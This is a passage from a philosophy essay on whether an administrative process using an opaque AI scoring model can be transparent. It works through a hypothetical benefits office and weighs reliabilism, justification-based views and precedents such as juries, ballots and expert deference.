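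In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021) holds that trust requires transparency, but that current methods do little to make complex models less opaque to most people. He thinks it more fruitful to make the surrounding social and technical system more trustworthy, because people's trust in AI depends on that system. A claimant might accept a score she cannot understand because she trusts the caseworker and the tribunal to catch mistakes. In this office she would be partly wrong, since the tribunal cannot catch a mistake in a score it never sees. The surrounding system therefore has to be open enough for people to find out whether it deserves their trust.

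Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, applies a similar idea to the design of AI systems. Writing about the safety of advanced AI, he argues against giving a large task to a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. In his open agency model, some AI models generate various plans, and independent critics help compare them and choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and money, while independent monitors help people revise it. Drexler specifies only the roles and how they relate, so an opaque model could fill any of them. The agency is open because plans pass between roles as descriptions that others can read, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

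The model in the benefits office outputs only a score. Under Drexler's pattern, it would have to produce a written note of what needs checking, such as an address that does not match. A second system would compare the note with the file before the caseworker saw either. This might well catch the out-of-date address before anyone lost her benefit. But the note need not reveal what produced the score, and Drexler says, "with caveats", that humans will be able to interpret the plans. He wants the critics to be diverse and independent, which would be hard if one model filled every role.

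### A bad rule applied to everyone

An office can apply a discriminatory rule with perfect regularity. Kroll and colleagues admit that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and describe further techniques for building anti-discrimination constraints into a system. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than the code.

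Loi and colleagues have a better answer, which treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient. They agree that an employer could consistently use a discriminatory rule, such as filtering job candidates by home address. But the employer would also have to publish its goals, how it translated them, and the results, so the public would have a chance to discover the discrimination and object.

This answer works only if the published results show the discrimination, and they may not. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Suppose the benefits model raised older people's scores for missing documents and lowered them for irregular earnings. It could flag 20 per cent of both older and younger claimants while judging them by different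 standards. Differences between small groups are also often just noise. If the office divided its 600 flagged claims among ten districts and three age bands, each combination would contain only 20 claims on average.

To detect unequal standards, Ferrara estimates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's group from these contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. An office could make this test a regular part of its procedure. But the test uses information about how the model reaches its results, so defenders of the procedure view can fully answer the objection only by making the component somewhat less opaque.

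### A claimant who wants her own reasons

An open procedure does not by itself meet Vredenburgh's concern that people need explanations to contest mistakes. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that without their challenges, an institution also loses an important warning that something has gone wrong. Loi and colleagues reply that design publicity meets a different demand, from people who judge the system from an impartial standpoint, and they do not claim that it does everything individual explanations are supposed to do. This reply does not help the claimant. Nor does their argument about exceptions apply to her if her address was out of date, because she is only asking the office to apply its usual rule to the right facts.

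Kroll and colleagues offer her more, because they require that each decision be reproducible from the rule and the inputs. The office could show her the inputs, correct the address and rerun the same version of the model. A new score of 66 would show that the office should have paid her without further review, and nobody would need to know how the model weighs addresses. This is a good reply when the facts are wrong. It does not help a claimant whose file is accurate but who suspects that the model penalises something irrelevant, because rerunning it would produce 74 again. It also does not help the student in Vaassen's example, who needs to know what the system rewards before he applies.

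*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* suggests that the problem of opacity may be overestimated, since many institutions use simpler models and there are promising ways to explain the outputs of complex ones. If so, these claimants may get an answer, but from a more transparent component rather than from the procedure around it.

### A rule that changes

If the vendor retrained the benefits model in June, the same file might score 66 in May and 74 in July. Some models update after every case, and Kroll and colleagues note that any disclosure about such a model is obsolete as soon as an authority makes it. Loi and colleagues consider models that change problematic for high-stakes decisions. They want operators at least to announce each retraining and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

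This reply succeeds for the benefits office. The office can keep one version for a fixed period, record which version scored each claim, and publish test results from before and after each change. But if a model updates after every claim, no two claimants are scored under quite the same rule. An office with such a model would have to either stop the updates or give up its promise of equal treatment under one rule.

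### Descriptions that would fit any office

The office might try to avoid that choice by saying that its real rule is its method of updating, which never changes, but almost any office is consistent by that standard. It could even announce that it combines data with professional judgement, which would be true however it treated its claimants. This objection threatens Kroll's argument more than it threatens design publicity. An office that bought a model because the salesman recommended it also had grounds of a sort, and Kroll admits that hardly anyone has worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible conduct.

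Defenders can reply that a description makes a procedure transparent only if people could discover that the description was false or object to what it reveals. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with the stadium. Security experts could object that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan, ethicists could dispute the definition of fairness, and campaigners could point to racial bias in the database of faces. If the benefits office published its threshold, the version of its model and an error rate from checked files, a journalist or a tribunal could prove that description wrong. The reply succeeds, but it makes the procedure view much more demanding, because an office that has never checked its files has no error rate to publish.

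## The view that reliability or justification can replace transparency

If the benefits office checked enough files, it might find that its model nearly always sends the right claims to the caseworker. Some philosophers think this finding would entitle the office to rely on the scores, even though nobody understands them. Others think the office owes claimants an explanation of why its decisions are correct, but that the explanation need not describe what the model did. Both are versions of the substitution view. Reliability and justification do not always occur together, since a model may be very reliable without producing any arguments, or often be wrong despite producing good ones.

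### Trusting a method because it is reliable

The fullest statement of the reliability version is a theory called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations from process reliabilism, the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Humphreys had already concluded in 2004 that scientists must stop insisting on transparency in computing, because no human can keep up with the calculations. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied computational reliabilism to medical AI.

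In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. By this he means that the algorithm would give true outputs most of the time on new cases of the appropriate kind, not only that it has done so in the past. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, because trained people operate it, and because other scientists can reject a bad observation. The comparison is slightly too favorable to opaque models, since the makers of a microscope know how it forms an image.

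Durán calls the evidence for reliability "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance, such as low error rates, careful handling of data, validation against independent results, and the use of techniques that have worked before.
- Scientific practice, meaning that the developers built in the concepts and theories of the field, and that people with the right expertise took part.
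- Social scrutiny, in which scientists and others debate the results, test them and try to replicate them.

Durán does not think good technical figures are enough to establish reliability. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, close to a perfect ranking. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that the original result was not an artefact. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contained no information about either.

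He contrasts it with BenevolentAI, which suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. The system used a search method with a good record and drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

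The benefits office would therefore have to show, in addition to a low error rate, that what the model predicts matches the legal conditions for the benefit and that welfare lawyers and claimants' groups had a chance to challenge the results. Durán admits that he has no full answer to how people should weigh such indicators when they conflict, and that the real difficulty is identifying the right ones for a specific case.

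### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to argue that trust does not require understanding. Citing a 2019 paper by the ethicist Alex John London, they attribute people's trust in such drugs mainly to the institutions that test and approve them. If large trials show that a drug is safe and effective, a patient gains little by refusing it until someone discovers how it works. This is the best argument for the reliability version, because nearly everyone already trusts drugs in this way.

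The benefits office lacks some of what makes this trust reasonable. A patient whose headache persists knows the drug has failed and can try another. When the office wrongly refuses a claim, it will count the case as a success in its own figures unless somebody reopens the file. Babic and colleagues also concede that people would not trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator didn't care about patients' safety. In the invented example, no regulator has tested the model, so claimants would have to take the word of the vendor and the office.

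### A good average and an unusual claimant

Suppose checks showed that the model had put 95 per cent of its 3,000 claims on the right side of the threshold, which leaves 150 errors. Suppose 60 of the claims came from people who had recently moved, and the model got half of those wrong. The other 2,940 claims would then contain 120 errors, or about 4 per cent. The office could truthfully tell a claimant who had recently moved that the model was 95 per cent accurate, even though that claimant's chance of a correct score was only 50 per cent.

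Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. After its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. A defender of reliability can therefore tell the office to measure errors separately for people who have moved. This is good advice if the office knows which groups to separate. But claimants differ in many ways, and the error rates become less certain as the groups get smaller, down to a single claimant with truly unusual circumstances.

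Measuring reliability also requires knowing the right answers. The Watson comparison shows how often the system agreed with local doctors, not whether its patients would have done better or worse. Durán also discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors assumed the rating predicted how patients would do under the same care, but it was statistically accurate and reflected differences in the care patients received. A hospital that used the rating to send people with asthma home could take away the care that had made the rating accurate. Doctors could object only because someone had found out how asthma affected the predictions, which an overall error rate would not have revealed.

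### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism for algorithms, but he argued that a system can stop counting as reliable after a single grave error, even if its error rate barely changes. One example is a face-recognition system with an excellent record that places an innocent person at a crime scene.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that whether users should go on trusting a system after a serious error depends on the cause. If the error was a random glitch, they were unlucky and can go on trusting the system. To find out, they can run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, the fault is almost certainly systematic. Durán traces systematic faults to the evidence on which people judged the system reliable. This evidence may hold only in certain conditions, as when a face-recognition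 system is used on people wearing surgical masks. It may be the wrong kind of evidence, like the accuracy figures for the network that was said to recognise criminals. Or an important check may be missing, as when NarxCare, a system that flags possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name.

Her case closely resembles that of the claimant with the out-of-date address. Since rerunning the model on the same file gives the same score, every mistake of this kind is systematic by Durán's test, including the ordinary ones that any predictive model makes about unusual people. The office could add a check on addresses, but somebody would first have to discover that the address caused the mistake. Durán says he is concerned with when people may keep believing that an algorithm is reliable, rather than with how to design algorithms that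 avoid such errors. His reply may well defend the theory without helping the person affected by the error.

A justified belief in a score does not settle what to do about it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns what to believe, from normative justification, which concerns what to do. They credit Durán and Jongsma with recognising that their own argument covers only the former. The benefits office might justifiably believe that a claim scoring 74 has a 40 per cent chance of failing, but it would still need a moral argument for delaying payment to a family with no other income.

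### Reasons that justify without explaining

The justification version starts by distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A caseworker might refuse a claim because she found the claimant rude, when the claimant's savings are also above the legal limit. Her motivating reason is bad, but the savings are a good normative reason for the same refusal.

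Babic and colleagues argue that an explanation of a decision should supply motivating reasons, and that the usual methods for explaining black boxes after the fact cannot do this. A justification needs only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They mainly want a justification of how the expected benefits and harms of using the model fall on different people. If a hospital uses a model to allocate donated organs, for instance, one of the most relevant questions is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, which an account of the calculation would not answer. This kind of justification is close to the design publicity that Loi and colleagues propose.

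A more ambitious form of the view requires a justification for each decision. Its defenders imagine a two-part system called Justifiable AI. A black-box model makes a recommendation to a person, who may accept or reject it. A second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, then writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. This argument need not reflect how the black box reached its result. The defenders claim that every good reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting such a justification.

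They illustrate this with Dave, a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but the side effects would take away his enjoyment of food, and in his culture sharing meals is much of what makes life worth living. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. The model recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with several things that matter in his case. If Susan learned only that ethnicity had influenced the model, she might reject good advice as prejudice. An argument that reminded her what food means to Dave would show her what she had missed.

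The example works because Susan can check the argument by talking to Dave, and because the model used ethnicity as a stand-in for something relevant. In a different case, learning that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation would be a good reason to investigate.

Defenders of justification use a real example that is harder to assess. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health providers used to allocate extra care, and found that it relied on expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same level of spending, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Defenders correctly point out that knowing exactly how the algorithm calculated spending would not have settled whether spending was the right thing to predict. But people could only ask that question once they knew that the algorithm predicted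 spending, and Loi and colleagues' translation transparency would provide that information.

### When the less accurate model has an argument

Defenders of Justifiable AI hold that written arguments can matter even when a more reliable model is available. Suppose model A is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no arguments, while model B is right 80 per cent of the time and does give them. A's better record is a reason to follow A when they disagree, but on this view the choice also depends on what B's argument contains. It may include a fact which shows that this is one of the 1 per cent of cases in which A is wrong. A's general record is then a poor guide to whether A is right this time.

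They are correct, but the reader would have to judge B's arguments very accurately. Suppose both models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. They will disagree on about 206 questions, with A right on 198 and B right on 8. Someone who always follows A gets those 8 wrong. Even if someone who reads B's arguments recognises all 8 good ones, she does better only if fewer than 8 of the 198 bad ones, or about 4 per cent, convince her.

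The defenders admit that people fall for bad arguments, but reply that an argument can give real support even if people are poor at telling when it does. They add that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones themselves, which is why journals use peer review. They also say that justification is not meant to replace reliability. This last reply is the most useful in practice, because if a developer could attach arguments to model A, nobody would have to give up accuracy to get them.

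### What a justification would do for a claimant

Defenders of this view think people should challenge a decision only if it fails the proper standards, and that how a model reached it is irrelevant. The benefits office already works much as they would like, since neither the tribunal nor the caseworker's written reasons refer to the score. If those reasons are sound, it is hard to say what the claimant has lost by not understanding the model. This is a strong answer to the component view, at least for the refusals.

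Babic and colleagues draw a similar lesson from American appeal courts. An appeal judge checks the trial judge's stated reasons and looks for legal errors, without trying to find out what really motivated the decision. But she usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them. A tribunal that reviewed the benefits office in this way would leave the wrong address uncorrected.

Defenders of Justifiable AI say that people can plan ahead better around reasonable standards than around a model's quirks. They imagine Sam, a black man who applies for a loan from a bank whose model penalises black applicants. He can't change his race, but he can look after his credit score, and a banker who insists on good reasons will judge him by it. The student in Vaassen's example would also have something to aim for if a person reviewed GOV-1's choices by standards the student could anticipate.

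The same example shows why this may not be enough. The defenders say that a bank could reasonably demand a credit score of 720 or accept a much lower one, since banks differ in how much risk they take. Sam's score is 680, so even if the bank promises to be reasonable, he cannot know whether he will get the loan.

Sam's case also raises a fairness problem. Suppose the bank rejects him for scoring below 720 but typically rejects similar white applicants only if they score below about 660. Each rejection letter is reasonable by itself, but together they hide discrimination. The defenders reply that auditors should compare the stated reasons across many cases, and that explaining Sam's rejection alone would not have exposed the double standard either.

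That reply works for a single number like a credit score, but a benefits refusal can rest on many different grounds. If a model cited missing documents in one letter and irregular earnings in the next, the letters would not contradict each other, even if the model checked older claimants' files much more closely for grounds to refuse. An auditor could notice this only by comparing refused claims with approved ones.

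### Sound arguments for wrong decisions

A model that can generate an argument for any recommendation will also generate arguments for wrong ones. Defenders of Justifiable AI think this may help people catch mistakes. They say an argument for a wrong decision must contain an error of fact or reasoning, which an expert can look for. They cite Huang and colleagues (2023) for evidence that language models fabricate more when asked to defend a falsehood. They do not claim that a model's stated reasons match what drove its output, which is a separate matter.

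But the error may be in the file, where someone who reads only the argument cannot see it. "The address on this claim does not match the city's register, so we should find out where she lives" is good reasoning from an out-of-date record. The caseworker would not find the error unless she rang the claimant. She might also ring fewer people. At present she has to find her own reasons in each of the 600 files, and she might stop looking if every file had a well-written case for refusal at the top.

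This means that a justification is only as good as the facts that go into it, and that claimants need some way to see and correct those facts. It does not defeat the justification version, because human officials also write good letters based on bad records.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

The substitution view would be easier to defend if opacity were bad only because of its consequences. Danaher asks in *The Threat of Algocracy* whether public decisions lose legitimacy as officials rely more on algorithms. Volkov reads him as blaming opacity for the loss and thinks this is too simple (*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, 2025). Volkov thinks opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which the public's rights are violated or the public is denied what it is owed. If he is right, an office that prevented all of those wrongs could keep its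 opaque model. Lazar would disagree, since he thinks that people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals already lack equal standing.

Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the way human rulers are, so critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for calling it illegitimate. Even if this is true of a society that algorithms govern, it does not apply to the benefits office, where the people in charge have the usual obligations of officials.

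Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary or poorly targeted. If they are right, the burden of proof shifts to the claimant, who has to show what an explanation would do for her. She can easily show this if her score was based on an out-of-date address, though seeing the inputs to the score might serve her just as well.

### What the office would still have to disclose

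Defenders of the substitution view can accept the component view's whole argument, and even agree that the process as a whole is opaque, without giving up the model. They ask whether the office needs to be transparent at all.

In practice, appeals to reliability or justification also require a good deal of openness. A claimant has no reason to accept a score based on tests that nobody outside the office has seen. Durán counts debates and replications as evidence, but other people can debate and replicate only what they have access to. Someone outside must also check arguments written by a second model, comparing them across cases and against the facts. Some political theorists go further and want institutions to justify their systems to the public by standards that citizens have settled politically.

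The substitution view is strongest as a reply to people who demand a model they can follow, and much weaker as a defence of an office that withholds its error rates, inputs and reasons for using the model. Such an office might have an excellent model, but its claimants could not check this, just as patients could not check a drug if its maker had hidden the trials.

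## Whether juries, ballots and experts set a precedent

An American jury can convict someone without giving a reason, and courts seldom let anyone ask the jurors for one afterwards. Most people would still call the trial open. Defenders of opaque models can argue from such cases that, if institutions people regard as transparent already contain parts nobody can inspect, the benefits office's procedure can also be transparent with an opaque model in it. The argument depends on why people accept the closed part of each institution, and on whether the same reasons apply to a model.

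### The jury room

When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars jurors from testifying about what they said to each other while deliberating or what influenced their votes. They may testify only about outside information or pressure that reached the jury, or a mistake on the verdict form. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the rule even to claims that jurors had drunk alcohol and used drugs during the trial. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), it made an exception for clear statements by a juror that racial bias led him to convict.

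The rule lets jurors speak freely and protects them from harassment by the losing side. People can tolerate it because so much happens in the open before the jurors start deliberating. Lawyers for both sides can object to prospective jurors. The defendant hears the evidence against him and can dispute it. If the evidence is too weak for any reasonable jury to convict, the judge can acquit him whatever the jurors think.

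The benefits office offers its claimants much less, because they never see what goes into the model. If jurors convicted someone based on a document the defence had not seen, they could testify about it under the exception for outside information, and the court might order a new trial. The out-of-date address is like that document because the claimant never saw it. The office could come closer to the jury's example by showing claimants their inputs before scoring them, which would not require anyone to understand the model.

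### The secret ballot

Election officials deliberately keep each voter's choice secret. A voter who could prove how she voted could sell her vote, and an employer or a husband could punish her for her choice. The count, however, is public. Observers from rival parties watch it and can compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. There are also ways to check a result without trusting the software that produced it.

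The ballot is a poor precedent for the benefits model because it hides an input, while everyone can follow the addition that turns votes into a result. In the benefits office, the inputs are ordinary facts about the claimant, and nobody can follow the step from those facts to the score. A vote also counts whatever the voter's reasons, so it cannot be mistaken in the way a score can. A score of 74 is a prediction, and hiding how it was produced may hide an error that somebody ought to correct.

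Ballot secrecy can protect voters by hiding their choices. The office could defend a closed model on similar grounds only if keeping it closed protected claimants. Secrecy may stop a few people from gaming the score, but it mainly protects the vendor's business. The model's complexity, which also makes it opaque, doesn't protect anyone.

### The official's mind

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. Their lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer, comparing him to a judge, who cannot be questioned about how he reached a decision. Courts normally review an official's record and stated reasons instead. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton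 Park v. Volpe* (1971), if an official made findings at the time of the decision, a court needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before it looks into his thinking.

This is the closest match to the benefits office, but it fits the caseworker better than the model. She keeps her thoughts to herself, but she writes a letter with reasons and has to defend it on appeal. The Secretary's order likewise came with findings that a court could compare with the evidence. The model's score comes with no findings, and the tribunal doesn't know it exists. A court can also lift an official's protection. If a judge suspected bad faith at the benefits office, she could order its managers to testify about why they bought the model, but none of them could explain why it gave this claimant a 74.

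### Whether machines face a higher standard

Questioning the Secretary might not have revealed much anyway, because people often don't know why they decided as they did. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues therefore argue that many proposals for explainable AI demand more of machines than any human decision-maker can provide. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but how her brain weighed them remains hidden. Appeals reveal little more, since appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly.

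According to the paper, involving more people in a decision doesn't solve the problem either. Members of a group have to justify themselves, but people may accept a justification without considering how good it is. In a well-known 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she said "because I have to make copies", though this gave them no information. The paper acknowledges that the experiment involved strangers in a queue, not a jury or a committee.

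According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard persists because people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues would apply one standard to people and machines, and make it stricter as the stakes rise. For low-stakes uses, it may be enough to certify a system in advance. For high-stakes uses such as parole decisions, independent reviewers should also check its results regularly. They support a right to an explanation, but think the explanation should resemble the ones people give each other. For example, we can explain that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Likewise, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. A likely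 exception to equal treatment is that regulators could reasonably hold AI to a higher standard if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

This argument supports the benefits office less than its managers might hope, because the office already requires the caseworker to give reasons for each refusal. Under an equal standard, the office would have to tell the claimant which factors raised her score, which it cannot do at present.

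Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max whose crash killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To learn from the crash, investigators had to find out that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. They could not have learned this from an explanation of the kind we give for people's actions, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that algorithms are easier to redesign than brains, so people bear more responsibility for what their algorithms do. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override.

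The example fits the out-of-date address well. The office would gain little from hearing that the model "believed" the claimant had moved. Someone has to discover that one mismatched record can push a claim over 70. However, Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this, because they say an explanation can suit one audience and be useless to another. An engineer may need design details that would only confuse a claimant. The remaining dispute is whether a machine's owner must be able to provide such details even though nobody demands them of a judge. The point about responsibility is a good reason to think the owner must.

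Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that when a model's internal features correspond to nothing in ordinary language, nobody can faithfully describe the model in terms of reasons, so people must fall back on describing its design. For example, a network that recognises dogs might rely on a formula that multiplies the colour values of several pixels. This argument is less convincing because, as Creel pointed out, someone can trace every step of a network and still not know why it classifies as it does.

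### Holding people to what they say

A tribunal can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim and compare her answer with how she treats other claims. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that this can make human decisions more transparent than machines' decisions, even if people often invent their reasons afterwards. Someone who states a reason tends to stick to it, partly because other people will object if she doesn't. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. Even if this was not her real reason, she is now under pressure to apply it to the next applicant.

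Peters draws on experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When they later chose between the same faces, they picked the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, false feedback about people's answers changed their views for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons. A program that explains a black-box model does not change the model in this way. If the program attributed a prediction of reoffending to a prisoner's age when the model had used ethnicity, the model would continue to use ethnicity.

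These experiments are good evidence about what people do after giving a reason, but they count against trusting the reason as an account of the original decision, because participants stuck to reasons that had played no part in their first choice. The caseworker's letter may therefore predict how she will treat next year's claims better than it explains why she refused this one. Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, and knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

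People accept juries and secret ballots even though jurors give no reasons for their verdicts and voters don't have to explain their votes. If being able to question an opaque part were a condition for accepting it, people would have to reject both.

### Failings that people already know about

Courts have had centuries to learn how people go wrong. They remove jurors who know the defendant and exclude evidence likely to inflame a jury more than inform it. Hill relies on similar familiarity with people in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but thinks its opacity is more dangerous because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. He worries that a model could discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways.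 He doesn't regard this as a double standard, since he would be equally wary of a new kind of human whose minds varied as much.

Hill offers little evidence of how unpredictable AI failures are. Familiarity with people's prejudices has not removed them, but it lets institutions know what to guard against. A court knows to ask whether a juror is related to the victim, while the benefits office had no reason to suspect that an old address could make someone lose her benefit.

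Hill also suggests that the difference might disappear if people had observed one slowly changing kind of opaque AI for a long time. The office could move in that direction by keeping the same model version for several years and recording every mistake it finds. A new version would bring new mistakes, so the office would have to start learning again.

### One model in place of many people

A biased jury can do terrible harm to one defendant, but the next defendant gets different jurors, whereas a widely used model repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it affects. That changes if many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because one person may then face arbitrary exclusion again and again. They point out that one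 system can replace thousands of people who each had their own criteria, including some bad ones.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about 3 people will be rejected by all five. If all five use one model that makes the same mistakes, 2,000 people will. The total number of wrong rejections is 10,000 in both cases, but under the shared model they all fall on the same 2,000 people.

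Zerilli and colleagues reply to a related worry, about scale, by pointing out that some human decisions also affect millions of people, as when a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They conclude that a wide reach only raises the stakes, which calls for more transparency from people and machines alike. This is a fair answer to the worry about scale, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about repeated exclusion. A supreme court publishes its reasoning, so lawyers can at least see a mistaken rule and campaign to change it. Someone whom the same model has rejected five times may not know that the rejections are connected.

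The claimant at the benefits office has no second office to try, and if she applies again next year with the same record, she will get the same score. But the office also has only one caseworker, whose prejudices would affect all 600 files, so replacing the model with that caseworker would not give claimants the protection that a fresh jury gives defendants. Once the office finds an error in the model, it can also fix it for everyone at once, which is easier than changing the habits of a hundred caseworkers.

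### Tracing a failure afterwards

After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. Schliesser (2026) argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that large language models make this way of learning from disasters harder. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a failure without being able to tell which instructions or internal states produced it. Schliesser says these models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable cost.

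Schliesser doesn't think language models create an entirely new problem. He agrees with a commenter that relying on them is similar to relying on human experts, and he regards bureaucracies as another source of opacity. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, distinguishes language models from bureaucracies because a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but no auditor can yet map how a language model arrived at its output. Schliesser likes the comparison, though he doesn't rule out that later models will be easier to audit.

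The concern applies less to the benefits model, because the office can correct an address and rerun the same version. If the office switched to a language model that the vendor kept changing, it might not be able to reproduce the original result.

Juries do badly by this standard. Rule 606(b) stops courts from finding out what went wrong in the jurors' discussion, even if they convicted an innocent person. But because the court kept a transcript, when DNA evidence clears a prisoner, investigators can still look for faults in what the jurors heard, such as a mistaken eyewitness or a false confession. This favours the procedure view, since good records make some of a jury's failures traceable even though its deliberations stay closed. However, the transcript helps trace only errors that came from outside the jury room, and won't show whether jurors were careless with sound evidence.

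### Experts as a better comparison

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks both sides of the debate about double standards wrongly compare AI with ordinary people, who are expected to explain themselves in terms that most people can follow. Nobody expects this of a specialist. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow all of her doctor's reasoning, yet she is sensible to take the doctor's advice. She can rely on institutions that license doctors and strike off bad ones, and on the fact that many doctors, trained independently, often reach the same conclusion.

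Ross adapts her conditions for trusting AI from the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer to experts. The table shows how her conditions apply to the benefits office.

| Ross's condition for using an opaque model | The benefits office |
|---|---|
| Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on this scale | Probably fails: at 600 files each, five caseworkers could review all 3,000 claims |
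| Transparent models are not practically capable of the task | Doubtful: interpretable models often do nearly as well on data in tables |
| Nobody can explain the model in the time available, despite a real effort | Unknown until the office pays someone to try |

So an argument for some opaque AI would probably rule out this use of it. Ross expects her conditions to exclude many systems already in use. She is more hopeful about tasks such as predicting extreme weather or protecting the food supply, where refusing to use an opaque model could itself lead to deaths.

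The comparison has a weakness even where the conditions hold. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient, but another doctor can usually follow it and object. Nobody can give such a second opinion on a model whose reasoning no human can follow. Ross suggests instead building several independent models, with different designs and training data, and checking whether they agree. This might work, but agreement would be weak evidence if the models had all learned from the same office's past refusals.

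Ross also concedes that AI lacks medicine's long record of success. She tentatively proposes counting a model's passes through its training data in place of years of experience. This seems mistaken, because going over old cases repeatedly does not show how well a model will do on new ones.

### What the precedent proves

A jury trial shows that a process can be transparent even if one part of it is opaque. Anyone can know the rules of the trial, who did what, what evidence the jurors heard and how they voted as a body. This is process transparency in the sense used here, even though nobody can find out why the jurors reached their verdict.

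Defenders of the component view can reply that people accept the verdict despite its opacity, because they have no better way to decide. Trials would then show that opaque decisions can be legitimate, but not that they are transparent. These defenders are right about the verdict itself, but they overlook how much the open parts of a trial contribute to its legitimacy. If the same jurors heard secret evidence and announced their verdict to an empty courtroom, few people would accept it, even if they convicted the same defendants.

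The precedent does not prove that an opaque model is acceptable in this office. The exception for juries is justified because the defendant can contest the evidence, and the exception for officials because courts review the record and reasons. The benefits office provides neither safeguard for the score. If it showed claimants their inputs and put the score before the tribunal, its case would be much closer to the jury's. It would still need some evidence that the model is good at finding doubtful claims, because a fair hearing on the inputs would not correct a model that scored them badly.

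## What can be known about a process without looking inside the model

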